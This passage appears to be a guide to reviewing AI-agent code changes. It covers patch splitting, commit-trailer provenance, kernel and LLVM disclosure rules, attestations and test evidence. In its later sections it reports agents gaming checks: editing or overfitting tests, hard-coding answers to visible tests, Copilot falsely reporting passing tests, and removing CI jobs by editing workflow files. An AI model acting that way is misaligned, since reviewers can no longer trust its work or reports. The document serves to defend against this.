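Many developers like the idea of splitting patches automatically. *Helping Developers Help Themselves* (2015) reports that 16 of 20 developers agreed with how a program split their own changes. *Decomposing composite changes for code review and regression test* (2019) reports that engineers at PayPal found a similar tool helpful. But both findings are based on opinions, and the developers in the 2015 study already understood the code.

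In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Marco di Biase and three colleagues measured how splitting a change affects its review. They recruited 12 professional developers and 16 graduate students and had them practise on JPacman, a game of about 3,000 lines. Everyone then reviewed the same two changes to the game. One gave an enemy new behaviour, and the other moved a shared method to a parent class. Together the changes covered about 100 lines in seven files and contained three planted defects. Half the participants received them as one PR and the other half as two.

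| | One mixed PR | Two separate PRs | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 possible | 20 | 17 | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Median review time | 13.9 min | 12.7 min | 0.66 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if separating the changes had no effect. Separation therefore didn't measurably help people find defects, and the small difference favored the unseparated changes. Separation didn't measurably save time either.

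The drop in false alarms is the only clear result, but it is statistically fragile. Di Biase and colleagues' published effect size implies that six of the 14 people with the mixed PR raised one false alarm each, compared with one of the 14 in the other group. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives a *p*-value of about 0.08. The researchers also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely.

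Screen recordings suggest how separation might prevent false alarms. Reviewers with separate PRs more often opened other files to see how the code was used. One reviewer with the mixed PR wrongly complained that only one class used a certain method, a mistake they could have caught by opening the other classes that used it. Three of the six false alarms came from reviewers who worked out the purpose of the change and then judged it without looking at the surrounding code, but reviewers who worked this way also found eight of the 20 defects.

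In this experiment, di Biase and colleagues found that separating changes increased context-seeking, but Lin and colleagues cite it as evidence of a decrease. The error matters because it suggests that splitting saves reviewers effort, when the observed benefit was more checking in about the same time.

Tao and Kim got a more encouraging result with 18 students. Each student reviewed six changes in the usual way, file by file, and six others divided by purpose. They answered questions such as what a change was for, where it removed a field, or whether anything in it looked wrong. Their mean score was 9.40 with the divided changes and 7.94 with the usual format (*p* = 0.01). They also took longer with the divided changes, 40.6 minutes compared with 35.9, possibly because the format was new to them.

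One of these changes shows how splitting might help a reviewer. A developer renamed a parameter from `force` to `forceOverwrite` but left the old name in the line that used it, so the setting no longer had any effect. The tests passed, and he noticed the mistake himself soon afterwards. Tao and Kim's program had put the faulty edit in its own group, separate from the main change.

The two experiments measured different things. Most of Tao and Kim's questions were about understanding, and a reviewer can understand a change without noticing its defect. Tao and Kim's design was also more sensitive, because it compared each student's own results across conditions. Di Biase and colleagues compared two groups of 14, so a few good reviewers could change the result.

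### From 100 lines to thousands

Fourteen people per group is too few to rule out a useful effect on the number of defects found. The published averages are compatible with people finding anywhere from 0.8 fewer to 0.4 more defects each, out of three, when the PRs are separate. Finding 0.4 more would be an improvement of about a quarter, and detecting that reliably would take roughly 70 people per group.

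Both studies used small patches, so repeating them with more participants wouldn't settle whether splitting helps with large ones. The changes in Tao and Kim's study averaged 38 lines, and the patch in the JPacman experiment was about 100 lines, a quarter of SmartBear's 400-line maximum. A reviewer can keep much of a change that size in mind even when it mixes two purposes, so splitting had little overload to relieve. Tao and Kim suspected that splitting might help more with larger changes, but they didn't test this.

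Splitting could also work less well on a large patch. Di Biase and colleagues gave people two PRs, but a 2,000-line patch split into 50-line commits has 40 commits. Reviewers may get tired before they reach the last commits, as they seem to with files at the end of a list, and they have to remember how the commits fit together.

Both experiments also used good splits. Di Biase and colleagues separated their two changes by hand, and Tao and Kim chose only changes that their program had divided correctly. They planned a further study of bad splits. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether RucTangle's commits help people review code. Until someone tests that, a team using such a tool is safer treating the tool's commits as a draft and keeping the original patch, so that a reviewer can check a suspicious hunk in its original context.

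## Recording what wrote a change and who answers for it

Someone who investigates a fault a year after the merge will read the commit message more warily if she knows that a program wrote both the code and the explanation. She also needs to know who asked for the change and who approved it. Together these facts are the change's provenance, and teams usually keep them in several places:

| Question | Usual place | Weakness |
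|---|---|---|
| Why did the code change? | Commit message | The writer may be mistaken or leave the reason out |
| Who submitted it? | Author field, `Signed-off-by` trailer | Anyone can type any name |
| Which tool and model helped? | `Assisted-by` trailer, PR label | Depends on honesty, or on the tool's settings |
| Which lines did the tool write? | Line-level attribution | Goes out of date as people edit the file |
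| What instructions did the tool get? | Stored session | Long, and may contain secrets |
| Who approved it? | PR page, signed attestation | An ordinary copy of the repository includes neither |

Every copy of the repository includes the commit message, and nobody can alter the message without changing the commit's ID. This makes it good evidence but hard to correct. A developer can add a forgotten PR label later, but someone else can remove it just as easily.

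### One commit message, line by line

Suppose an agent makes the delivery fix at Maria Keller's request, and her colleague Jonas Weber reviews it. The commit might read:

```
Free delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros

The terms of sale promise free delivery from 50 euros, but the code charged 5 euros for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. The finance department confirmed that the total is the one after discounts.

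An agent wrote the code and the test. Maria Keller read both.

Fixes: 3f9c2ab71d04 ("Add delivery charges")
Assisted-by: ExampleAgent:4.2 [codegen, tests]
Signed-off-by: Maria Keller <maria@shop.example>
Reviewed-by: Jonas Weber <jonas@shop.example>
```

Git prints the top line of the commit message in short listings. The paragraph below it gives the reason for the change, which the diff can't show. It also keeps the answer to the reviewer's question about discounts, which would otherwise exist only on the PR page. The sentence about the agent records, for human readers, how the person and the agent divided the work.

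The last four lines are trailers, which programs can search. `Fixes` names the commit that introduced the fault, so anyone who copied that commit into an older release knows to copy the correction too. `Assisted-by` names the tool and its version. The bracketed list follows an idea from Konstantin Ryabitsev, a kernel developer, who said in reply to Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* that he had taught his agent to note what it had done, for example "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". Maria uses `Signed-off-by` to certify that she has the right to submit the code under the project's licence. `Reviewed-by` names the second person. Somebody has to add that line after the review, and doing so gives the commit a new ID, so many teams on GitHub leave the approval on the PR page.

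This command lists each commit with the tool that helped to write it:

```
git log --format='%h %(trailers:key=Assisted-by,valueonly)'
```

Git looks for trailers only in the last paragraph of a commit message. If a tool adds a blank line and then its own trailer, Git no longer finds the trailers above it. Git also doesn't check whether the trailers or the author's name are true. The name is text that a developer types into a settings file.

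### Three trailers that people confuse

| Trailer | Claim | Use with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| `Co-authored-by` | The named party wrote part of the change | GitHub lists the agent beside the human author |
| `Assisted-by` | A tool helped | Names the tool without calling it an author |
| `Signed-off-by` | A person certifies the right to submit the code | Only for people |

`Co-authored-by` is common because some agents add it by default. It lists a program alongside colleagues who can explain their work and fix it later. The Linux kernel has a similar trailer, `Co-developed-by`, but each co-developer named there must also sign off, which agents are not allowed to do. Sasha Levin, a kernel developer at Nvidia, used `Co-developed-by` when he first tried to disclose his use of a language model in 2025. This drew an amused reply, according to LWN, a news site that covers the kernel, and another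 developer suggested `Assisted-by` instead.

A `Signed-off-by` line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), which covers where the code came from and whether the submitter may pass it on. People often read more into the line than that, but a submitter could sign off code they had never run. In the kernel, each maintainer who forwards a patch adds another sign-off, so these lines also show the route the patch took.

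### Why Linux and LLVM hold a person responsible

The Linux kernel's current *AI Coding Assistants* document forbids AI agents from adding `Signed-off-by` tags because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility for the contribution. An assistant may find a bug and write the fix, but it must never send anything itself.

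LLVM, a widely used collection of compiler tools, also requires a responsible person, but its *AI Tool Use Policy* doesn't base this on a legal certificate. Contributors can use any tool, but they have to read and review everything a model wrote before they ask anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it during review. The contributor is always the author. LLVM advises newcomers to start with small changes they fully understand. Contributors also have to name the tool in the PR description, commit message or wherever authorship appears, according to It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code, But Not Without Conditions*.

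LLVM introduced its policy because it had received more and more AI-assisted "nuisance contributions" over 2025, as it explained in the commit message, LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. It now wants a human author to vouch that each contribution is worth the time it takes to review. LLVM's rule protects reviewers' time, while the kernel's ban on agent sign-offs starts from a legal question. Both rules match how developers already work. Ververs and colleagues found that humans remained accountable in 2025 and 2026, even as agents took over more of the other tasks.

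Other projects have gone further. NetBSD bans AI-written code, and Mesa, a graphics library, requires contributors to understand any generated code they submit, according to Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans* (2026). *Investigating Agentic AI Contributions on "Good First Issues" in Open-Source Projects* (Sabău, 2026) reports that Ghostty, a terminal program, requires contributors to explain every change without help from AI, and publicly lists and blocks repeat offenders. A contributor can add a sign-off with one keystroke, but a reviewer can at least test their understanding by asking a question.

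Sabău also recounts a case from early 2026 in which an agent submitted a PR to matplotlib, a Python plotting library. A maintainer closed it because the project had reserved the task for people. The agent responded with a blog post in which it called the decision gatekeeping. Under LLVM's rule, a named person would have had to read the PR before submission and answer for it afterwards.

### How the kernel adopted a label and dropped it

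Levin also submitted a patch for version 6.15 of the kernel without disclosing that a language model had written all of it, including the change description, according to a Tom's Hardware article reproduced on SoylentNews. The patch worked but slowed the kernel in some way, despite review and testing. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, acknowledged that nobody had reviewed it properly, partly because it had no label.

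Developers were already arguing about where a label should go. In the discussion of *[RFC PATCH] docs* (2025), a proposal for a disclosure tag, Ryabitsev wanted the information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a series of patches, and not in the trailers. At a summit late that year, maintainers agreed that a human must answer for every patch and that submitters should disclose their tools. Levin promised to write this down without committing to enforce it, as It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports. The rule came out with Linux 7.0, and the project then weakened it twice within a year:

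| Version | Example of the required line |
|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, spring 2026 | `Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse` |
| After the July 2026 proposal | `Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle sparse` |
| Current | None |

Christian Brauner, who wrote the July patch that Corbet posted, argued that model names gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. Carvalho Chehab (2026), in *Re: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, quotes a practical objection from Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, that some developers use unreleased models whose names are not public. Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches, so even an honest contributor's label could disappear.

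Jeff Layton of Red Hat wanted to abolish the tag. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, opposed this in the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026). He didn't care which model a contributor had used and would have accepted a made-up name. He wanted to know when a language model was involved so that he could review the patch accordingly, and said he already found the tag useful.

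On 8 October 2026, at their next summit, in Prague, the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. By LWN's count, 1,884 of the 18,533 changes in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate, about 10%, had the tag, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). One maintainer guessed that about 90% of contributors used language models. The day after the agreement, Levin, who had drafted the original document, posted the patch to remove the tag. Kroah-Hartman had changed his mind and supported removing it, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*.

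When only 10% of changes are tagged as AI-assisted, a reviewer learns almost nothing about the other 90%. Suppose AI had helped with 60% of the changes and every tag was truthful. Of every 100 changes, 90 would be untagged, and about 50 of those would be AI-assisted. An untagged change would therefore have about a 55% chance of being AI-assisted, hardly lower than the 60% a reviewer would assume without checking for a tag. The tags that contributors did add were still informative, which explains how Kroah-Hartman could find them useful in July even though the system as a whole was failing.

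### The case for and against compulsory disclosure

Laurent Pinchart, a kernel developer who opposed the removal, argued that a rule is useful even if some people break it, because it makes the project's expectations clear. He also feared that without a rule, contributors would push back when a maintainer asked about AI. Torvalds replied that he expected people to understand what they were doing, whatever tools they used. Pinchart could accept this and still want disclosure, because it helps a reviewer decide where to look before she knows how well the submitter understands the code.

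Enforcing disclosure is harder. In the thread *Coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), a developer points out that a contributor who denies using AI can't be proved wrong, even when a patch has many signs of it. Compulsory disclosure then mainly burdens honest people, who may expect to suffer for disclosing. According to Linux Stans, some kernel contributors knew the rule but kept quiet partly because they feared a backlash, and Torvalds worried that the tag might scare people away from the tools.

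Sabău tested whether disclosing AI help makes a PR less likely to be accepted. He used GitHub Copilot to prepare 90 PRs and submitted them to 45 open-source projects, for tasks the projects had marked as suitable for newcomers. In projects without any AI configuration of their own, he disclosed the agent's help in some PRs but not in others. Disclosure made no meaningful difference to acceptance. Few maintainers expressed distrust of AI as such, and those who rejected a PR on AI-related grounds usually doubted that a person had overseen it properly.

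The result is reassuring, but the experiment was small. The 90 PRs fell into three groups, or about 30 each if the groups were equal. If projects accepted around half of the PRs, a comparison of two such groups has a margin of error of roughly 25 percentage points, so a fairly large penalty could have gone unnoticed. Maintainers may also be kinder to newcomers. Most of the PRs that failed to merge had gone stale, which doesn't show what anyone thought of the label.

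The Linux Foundation's 2026 survey documents the burden on reviewers, but doesn't test whether a disclosure rule reduces it. TechRadar's *AI is helping coders save time* reports that respondents described a quarter of PRs as low-quality "AI slop", and that 71% of maintainers agreed that AI had lowered the barrier to contributing. Only 61% said that they reviewed code in detail before submitting it. The other 39% would not meet the rules at either LLVM or the kernel, even if they disclosed their use of AI. Hilary Carter, who leads the foundation's research, called for projects to make contributors responsible for testing and disclosure.

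Disclosure is more useful if it covers what the tool did. A developer in the kernel debate suggested adding comments to the tag, ranging from "translate commit message" to an admission that the submitter has no clue what the patch does. Brauner (2026), in *Re: simplify attribution*, replied that each part of the kernel should set its own requirements. A reviewer can read the code as usual if the tool only translated the commit message, but a patch that its submitter doesn't understand may not deserve a review.

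### Disclosure for the reviewer or for the archive

Participants at the Prague summit suggested that contributors put this information in the cover letter. Kubernetes, a system for running software on many servers, already had a similar policy. According to another developer in the *Simplify attribution* thread, it requires disclosure but forbids trailers that credit an AI tool. A cover letter has room for a full explanation, and reviewers see it when they need it, so the change is no harder to review. But it is harder to audit, because the cover letter isn't part of the commit and anyone who later finds a faulty line has to search the mailing-list archive for the explanation.

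LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) makes this objection more strongly, predicting that nobody will easily be able to tell whether a language model introduced a defect. This was largely true already, because 90% of changes had no tag. LPAR also warns that the kernel's licence could become unenforceable in the United States, where purely AI-generated material gets no copyright and applicants for registration have to disclose which parts a machine wrote. But the `Assisted-by` tag covered a whole commit, so keeping it would not have shown which lines were generated. Removing it also would not affect the copyright in decades of code that people wrote.

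A company can require disclosure more easily than the kernel project can. It can choose which agents its engineers use, set those agents to add a trailer, and have CI reject any agent's PR that lacks one. Disclosure then doesn't depend on engineers remembering to label their changes or being willing to admit they used AI. The kernel's 10% reflects voluntary labelling by thousands of contributors, many of them newcomers, so it doesn't show what labelling can achieve elsewhere. Even automatic systems miss some code, as Anthropic says of its own.

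### What a signature proves

A commit's ID is a hash, a code that Git computes from the files, the previous commit, the message, the names and the dates. Changing any of these changes the ID, so an auditor who noted the ID last year can tell whether she is looking at the same commit, but not whether the name in it is genuine.

A developer can sign a commit with a private key (`git commit -S`), and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that whoever controlled Maria's key signed exactly these files and this message. It doesn't show that she wrote or read the code, or that the trailers are true. If her agent works on her computer while the key is unlocked, it can sign commits in her name. She can prevent this by giving the agent its own account and key, and by keeping hers on a device she has to touch for every signature.

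Jonas approves the change after Maria has signed the commit, so her signature can't cover his approval. An attestation can. In-toto, an open framework for such statements, has a format with three parts: the subject, the type of statement and its content. A signature covers all three. In simplified form, an attestation for the delivery fix might be:

```
subject:    commit 8d41f0c27b95
type:       code review
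content:    approved by jonas-weber, 5 October 2026, 14:20
signed by:  the company's code-hosting service
```

The company can store this separately and check it years later, even if the company has moved to another host. But the hosting service can confirm only what it observed. It can confirm that somebody logged in as Jonas pressed the button, but not whether Jonas read the diff.

SLSA, a set of security requirements for the way organisations produce software, builds on such attestations. Its version 1.2 added four levels for source code:

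| Source level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | The code is under version control |
| 2 | The host preserves the history and issues an attestation for each new revision |
| 3 | The host continuously enforces the organisation's own rules, such as passing tests |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change on a protected branch |

At level 4, the two people can be the submitter and a reviewer, or two reviewers. An agent doesn't count as a person. This closes a loophole created when an agent opens PRs from its own account. Suppose Maria asks an agent for a change, the agent submits it, and she approves it. The PR page shows an author and a different approver, but only one person was involved.

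The levels concern control of the repository and don't require anyone to name the model that wrote the code. A team that wants a signed record of the model can define its own type of in-toto statement.

### What auditors ask for

Companies that handle payments or other people's data often have to prove that nobody can change their software alone. If a company relies on people to review its own software before release, PCI DSS 4.0.1, the payment-card industry's security standard, requires someone other than the author to review each change and management to approve it. SOC 2, an audit report that many software companies give their customers, has a broader criterion, under which a company is expected to authorise, document, test and approve changes but can choose how.

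An auditor typically takes the list of changes from a period, picks a sample, and asks for the request, the approval and the test results for each. The auditor also checks the settings to see whether an administrator could have bypassed the rules. Required approval by a second person fits this procedure well because the code host enforces it and keeps the evidence.

The procedure is less good at checking the quality of review. The 6,000-line agent PR that someone approved in four minutes has an author, a different approver and passing tests, so it would meet the procedure's requirements. An approval can also be out of date. If Jonas approves the fix and the agent then pushes another commit, GitHub keeps his approval by default, and he may never see the new code. A team can turn on a setting that cancels approvals after every push, which matters more with agents because they can keep revising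 a PR as long as CI keeps failing.

A company also has to decide who counts as the author of agent-written code. The safest choice is the engineer who requested the change, because a second human then has to review it, whichever account opened the PR.

### Attribution line by line

The `git blame` command shows which commit last changed each line of a file, and under whose name. It doesn't distinguish lines that Maria typed from lines her agent wrote in the same commit. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published a draft format called Agent Trace in early 2026 to record that difference. A shortened record for the delivery fix would look roughly like this:

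```
{
  "version": "0.1.0",
  "vcs": { "type": "git", "revision": "8d41f0c27b95" },
  "files": [{
    "path": "shipping.py",
    "conversations": [{
      "contributor": { "type": "ai", "model_id": "example/4.2" },
      "ranges": [{ "start_line": 3, "end_line": 3 }]
    }]
  }]
}
```

The record attributes line 3 of the file to a model. It can also list a contributor as human, mixed or unknown, and it can link to the conversation that produced the line. An investigator could trace a faulty comparison to the request behind it in two steps.

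Keeping the link intact is the hard part. If someone inserts ten lines at the top of the file, line 3 becomes line 13, and a tool has to trace it back through the history or recognise its content. The draft leaves storage to each tool. Git notes are one option because they attach extra information to a commit without changing its ID, but Git doesn't copy them by default when someone clones a repository. It is also unclear how to label a line that an agent wrote and a developer then half rewrote. "Mixed" would be accurate, but that label may soon apply to most of the file.

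### How records lose or distort information

Squashing commits can lose much of this record. Suppose Maria's branch has five commits, two of them with an `Assisted-by` trailer, and GitHub squashes them on merging. If the project uses only the PR title as the new message, both trailers disappear from the main line. If it joins the old messages together, a trailer can end up in the middle of the text, where Git's trailer commands don't detect it. The new commit also has a new ID, so Agent Trace records and attestations that name the old commits no longer match any commit on the main line. GitHub signs the squashed commit with its own key instead of Maria's, so the "Verified" badge now shows that GitHub created it.

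A team that squashes commits can avoid most of these losses by treating the PR description as the lasting record. A script copies the description's trailers into the final commit message, and the code host issues the attestation for the commit that reaches the main branch.

Labels also mean different things under different tools. One agent may add its name to every commit by default, even if it only corrected a spelling mistake. When a developer pastes 300 lines from a chat window, the commit doesn't record that an AI wrote them. A count of trailers therefore reflects the tools' default settings as much as the amount of AI-written code. The AIDev dataset has the same weakness.

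A complete record can still be wrong. Pham and Ghaleb found that agents were slightly weaker than people at summarising whole PRs, and that commit-message length was the best predictor of a description's quality. They take this as a sign that agents rely on the individual commits and don't reason about the PR as a whole. If a later commit reverses an earlier one, a summary built that way can describe code that is no longer there.

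Descriptions can also become outdated during review. Nearly half of the merged Claude Code PRs in Watanabe and colleagues' study changed after submission. Suppose the first version of the delivery fix compares the threshold with the total before discounts, and Jonas has Maria correct this. If nobody updates the description, the permanent record will contradict the code, and a developer who trusts the record may reintroduce the error.

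Before merging, a reviewer can check that each claim in the description has a hunk that carries it out, and that each hunk has a claim that explains it. A hunk without a claim may be an unrequested extra, like the renamed function in the six-file fix. An agent can draft this comparison, and kernel developers are already using models on related tasks. According to LWN's report, as quoted by LPAR, Torvalds ends each of his sessions with a couple of hours of cleanup, which includes checking that the code matches the comments. Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) reports that other kernel developers have secured a budget for Meta's models to review patches and to write and edit commit messages. They run several models on each patch to weed out false claims. If models both write and check the descriptions, though, the description and the check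 may contain the same mistake about what the code was supposed to do.

### Keeping prompts and sessions

The stored session is the fullest record of why an agent made an edit. It contains the request, the user's corrections, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the attempts it abandoned. If Maria wrote "leave the Irish threshold alone" halfway through, the session shows that the agent left that line unchanged on purpose.

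A session is less useful for reproducing the change. The same prompt can produce different code on a second run, and the provider may have withdrawn the model by then. Any explanation the agent gave is also generated text, so it shows what the agent wrote at the time but may not describe what caused the edit.

Privacy and security are the strongest reasons for caution about saving agent sessions. An agent that investigates a failed payment may print a customer's name and address from a log, or a password from a settings file, and this output is saved in the session. The session may also include an engineer's remarks about a colleague. If Maria commits the session to the repository, everyone who copies the repository gets it. To remove it, the company has to rewrite the repository's history and find every copy. The company should keep sessions outside the repository, restrict who can read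 them, scan them for secrets and delete them after a fixed period.

Session records are easier to store than to read. A company whose agents run 1,000 sessions a day at 2 megabytes each would accumulate about 500 gigabytes over 250 working days, which is cheap to keep. But a 2-megabyte session could hold about 300,000 words, more than most novels, and no reviewer will read that much for a 60-line change.

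For most changes, it is probably enough to include the human side of the session in the PR description, meaning the original request and each later instruction, with secrets removed. This may be only a few hundred words, and a reviewer needs it to tell a requested change from one the agent added unprompted. For sensitive code, such as a bank's interest calculation, the company can also keep the full session and put its hash in a commit trailer. An investigator can then confirm that nobody has altered the session since the commit. When the retention period ends, the company can delete the session without changing the project's history.

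## Tests as evidence that a change works

A commit message can give the reason for the delivery fix, but it can't show that the new code charges the right amount. To check that, a reviewer has to run the code or rely on a record of someone else running it. "All tests pass" is a poor record because it doesn't name the tests or the version of the code, and it could be true even if no test covers delivery charges.

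### Weak and strong evidence for the same fix

Suppose an agent changes the comparison from `>` to `>=`, reports that all tests pass, and adds this one:

```
def test_order_of_exactly_50():
    assert shipping_cost(50) is not None
```

The report is true, but the reviewer learns from it only that the function returns something other than `None`. The old code returned 5, so it passes the new test too.

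For the same one-character fix, the agent could have added one test that an order of 50 euros costs nothing to deliver and another that an order of 49.99 euros costs 5. The PR could then include this record:

```
Command:       pytest test_shipping.py
Before:        commit 71c0e9a4d2b8 plus the new tests
               FAILED test_order_of_exactly_50_ships_free
               assert 5 == 0
               1 failed, 2 passed
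After:         commit 8d41f0c27b95
               3 passed
Edited tests:  none
Not tested:    vouchers, the basket page, other currencies
```

Anyone can repeat the command. The commit IDs matter because the agent may push again after the run, and the old result doesn't cover the new code. The failing line shows that the test detects the fault the customer reported. The 49.99-euro test correctly passes on both versions, because the fix isn't meant to change the price of smaller orders. The last line shows what the reviewer still has to check herself, and she may decide that vouchers need a test before the merge.

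To get the "before" result, the agent or the reviewer puts the old code next to the new tests:

```
base=$(git merge-base origin/main HEAD)
git restore --source="$base" shipping.py
pytest test_shipping.py    # the new test should fail
git restore shipping.py
pytest test_shipping.py    # all tests should pass
```

The test also has to fail on the old code for the right reason. If a change adds a function and the test imports it, the test fails on the old code with an import error, whether or not the new function works. The reviewer therefore needs to see the error message as well as the word "FAILED".

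The record of a change meant to make a program faster should include timings from before and after the change, on a realistic amount of data. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) reports that in 17 of 28 merged performance fixes by agents, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code. A faster program should usually give the same results, so this isn't a fault in itself, but such tests can't show that the program got faster. When the researchers measured 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the intended improvement on the main workload and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse.

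### How often agents supply matching tests

Existing tests often miss the code an agent changes. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 PRs from AIDev. Existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java but 27.0% in Python, and they ran none of the changed lines in 64.8% of the Python PRs. Agents changed tests in 49.6% of the PRs that changed code. When agents changed both, their tests increased coverage of the changed lines in only 35.9% of Java PRs and 22.5% of Python PRs, according to a summary of the study by Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*.

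Milanese and colleagues compared 114,134 merged PRs from 391 Java projects. Overall, PRs with detectable agent involvement changed tests about as often as those without (60.1% and 59.4%). But among PRs of equal size in the same project, the odds of changing tests were 1.65 times as high for agent PRs. If people change tests in 60% of their PRs, that would mean about 71% for agents. This difference doesn't show in the overall figures because both agent use and testing habits vary between projects.

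A test file may still have little to do with the change it accompanies. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) tried to measure whether each kind of change came with the matching kind of check. They paired 1,454 agent PRs from AIDev with human PRs from the same projects. A language model judged three of the four kinds of match, and a fixed rule decided the fourth by looking for a unit test in the diff or a likely one elsewhere in the project.

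| Change and its matching check | Agent PRs without the check | Human PRs without the check | VeeReview's agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and evidence that the change meets it | 64.8% | 74.0% | 4% |
| System behaviour and a system test | 56.8% | 70.1% | 32% |
| Interface and an integration test | 61.2% | 64.5% | 60% |
| Function logic and a unit test (rule) | 42.3% | 48.4% | 44% |

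The percentages in the second and third columns exclude PRs to which the check didn't apply. Agents did better on all four checks, although Dautovi and Wu had predicted they would do worse. The difference for integration tests could be due to chance.

The last column is a good reason to distrust these results. Dautovi and Wu had set a minimum of 80% agreement in advance, and VeeReview fell far short of it. The two human raters hardly agreed with each other either (a kappa of 0.154, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The model also changed about a quarter of its verdicts when it judged the same PRs again.

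Part of the agents' apparent lead may come from presentation. Agent PRs more often linked to a bug report or request (29.7% against 11.6%) and more often included tests (32.5% against 23.7%). After adjustment for these differences and for size, the gap in matching checks nearly disappeared for the fixed rule but remained at 7 to 11 percentage points for the three matches the model judged. The model was also plainly wrong in 21 of the 77 cases where it wrote that a PR added no test, because the diff contained a test file. A script can check for test files more reliably.

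### Why a green result can mislead

The green mark that many hosting sites show when CI passes can be misleading, because an agent that misreads the task will probably write its test from the same misreading. That test may even fail before the change and pass after it. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) cites experiments in which language models often wrote tests that treated the program's current behavior as correct, even when it was a bug.

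A test may also check too little. Banik and colleagues classified 80.2% of 86,156 changes to test files in AIDev as having weak assertions or none. This figure overstates the problem, because an agent that edits one line of an existing test file may leave good assertions untouched outside the diff. Among newly created files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. The classification is also based on the form of the code, so it counts a bare true-or-false check as weak, although `assert ships_free(50)` would be a good test of the delivery rule.

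A test can look thorough while checking almost nothing. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, GPT-5.4 had to test a function that processes incoming mail. Its test used a case in which the program had already seen every message, and asserted that the function returned 0, made no calls and left two messages in place. All three assertions still held when the researchers replaced the whole function with `return 0`.

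The agent may also have changed the tests or written code that suits only them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes test-oracle tampering, such as changing an expected output or skipping a test, from visible-test overfitting. In the shop, one test says that delivery of a 60-euro order to Ireland costs 5 euros. An agent could leave the old 50-euro threshold in place and pass the test with this line, although a 65-euro order to Ireland would still wrongly ship free:

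```
if country == "IE" and total == 60: return 5
```

To provoke such behaviour, researchers built ImpossibleBench, a benchmark of tasks that no legitimate solution can pass, so any pass is a sign of cheating. *Truthgate* (2026) reports that leading models often passed, sometimes by editing the tests and sometimes by redefining how the program compares values. *SpecBench* (2026) measures the gap between an agent's score on the tests it can see and its score on hidden tests. Some agents had stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table. Others had built features that worked alone but failed together, which can happen without any attempt to cheat.

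It is unclear how common tampering is in ordinary PRs. In the Java projects, agent PRs modified and deleted existing tests less often than human PRs of the same size, and when they did modify tests, they added assertions more often. This is reassuring, but Milanese and colleagues studied only merged PRs, so their sample would leave out any tampering that reviewers caught and rejected.

When CI passes after a test edit, the result can be hard to interpret, even for a reviewer who can read the PR discussion. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, describe a PR in which Copilot reported that all tests were passing while CI still failed. After more failed attempts, Copilot changed the tests to match the component's behavior, and CI passed. The old tests may have been out of date, or the component may have been wrong.

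### Agreeing the tests before the code

Maria can reduce the risk of a shared misunderstanding by approving examples before the agent writes any code:

| Country | Basket | Voucher | Delivery charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 49.99 | none | 5 |
| Germany | 50.00 | none | 0 |
| Ireland | 75.00 | 10.00 | 5 |
| Ireland | 80.00 | 10.00 | 0 |

She can check these four lines against the terms of sale without reading any Python. The agent turns them into tests, runs them to see which fail, and commits them. It then writes the code without touching the test file. CI can enforce this by comparing the file with the approved commit:

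```
git diff --quiet "$APPROVED" HEAD -- test_delivery.py
```

The command fails if anything in the file has changed. Maria can also keep a few examples where the agent can't read them and have CI run them. Code with a special case for each visible example would probably fail the hidden examples.

The table, like a plan, covers only the cases somebody thought of. If it had no voucher column, the agent could use either total and still pass every test.

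### Reviewing test edits and rerunning the tests

Some changes to existing tests are necessary. If the shop really does raise the Irish threshold from 50 euros to 70, an old test that a 60-euro order ships free has to change. The reviewer needs to see such edits separately from the new tests, ideally in their own commit with a reason for each. She can also run the old tests against the new code:

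```
git restore --source="$base" test_shipping.py
pytest test_shipping.py
```

Each failure points to behaviour that the PR has changed, or to a function that it has renamed or removed. She can compare the list of failures with the request. For the original delivery fix, the list should be empty. She can also compare how many tests ran on each branch. If the main branch ran 412 tests and the PR runs 409, somebody should find the missing three.

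The final test run should start from a fresh copy of the exact commit, because the agent's own folder may contain a file it forgot to commit or a package it installed by hand. CI normally provides a clean copy, but ordinary PR checks on GitHub use the PR's own version of the workflow file, so an agent can remove a failing job by editing that file. A team can prevent this by requiring a named person's approval for changes to the file, or by keeping the required checks somewhere the agent can't write.

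The record should list every run, including failures. If a timing fault makes a test fail half the time, an agent that runs it up to three times has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting a pass.

### Checking a rule on many random inputs

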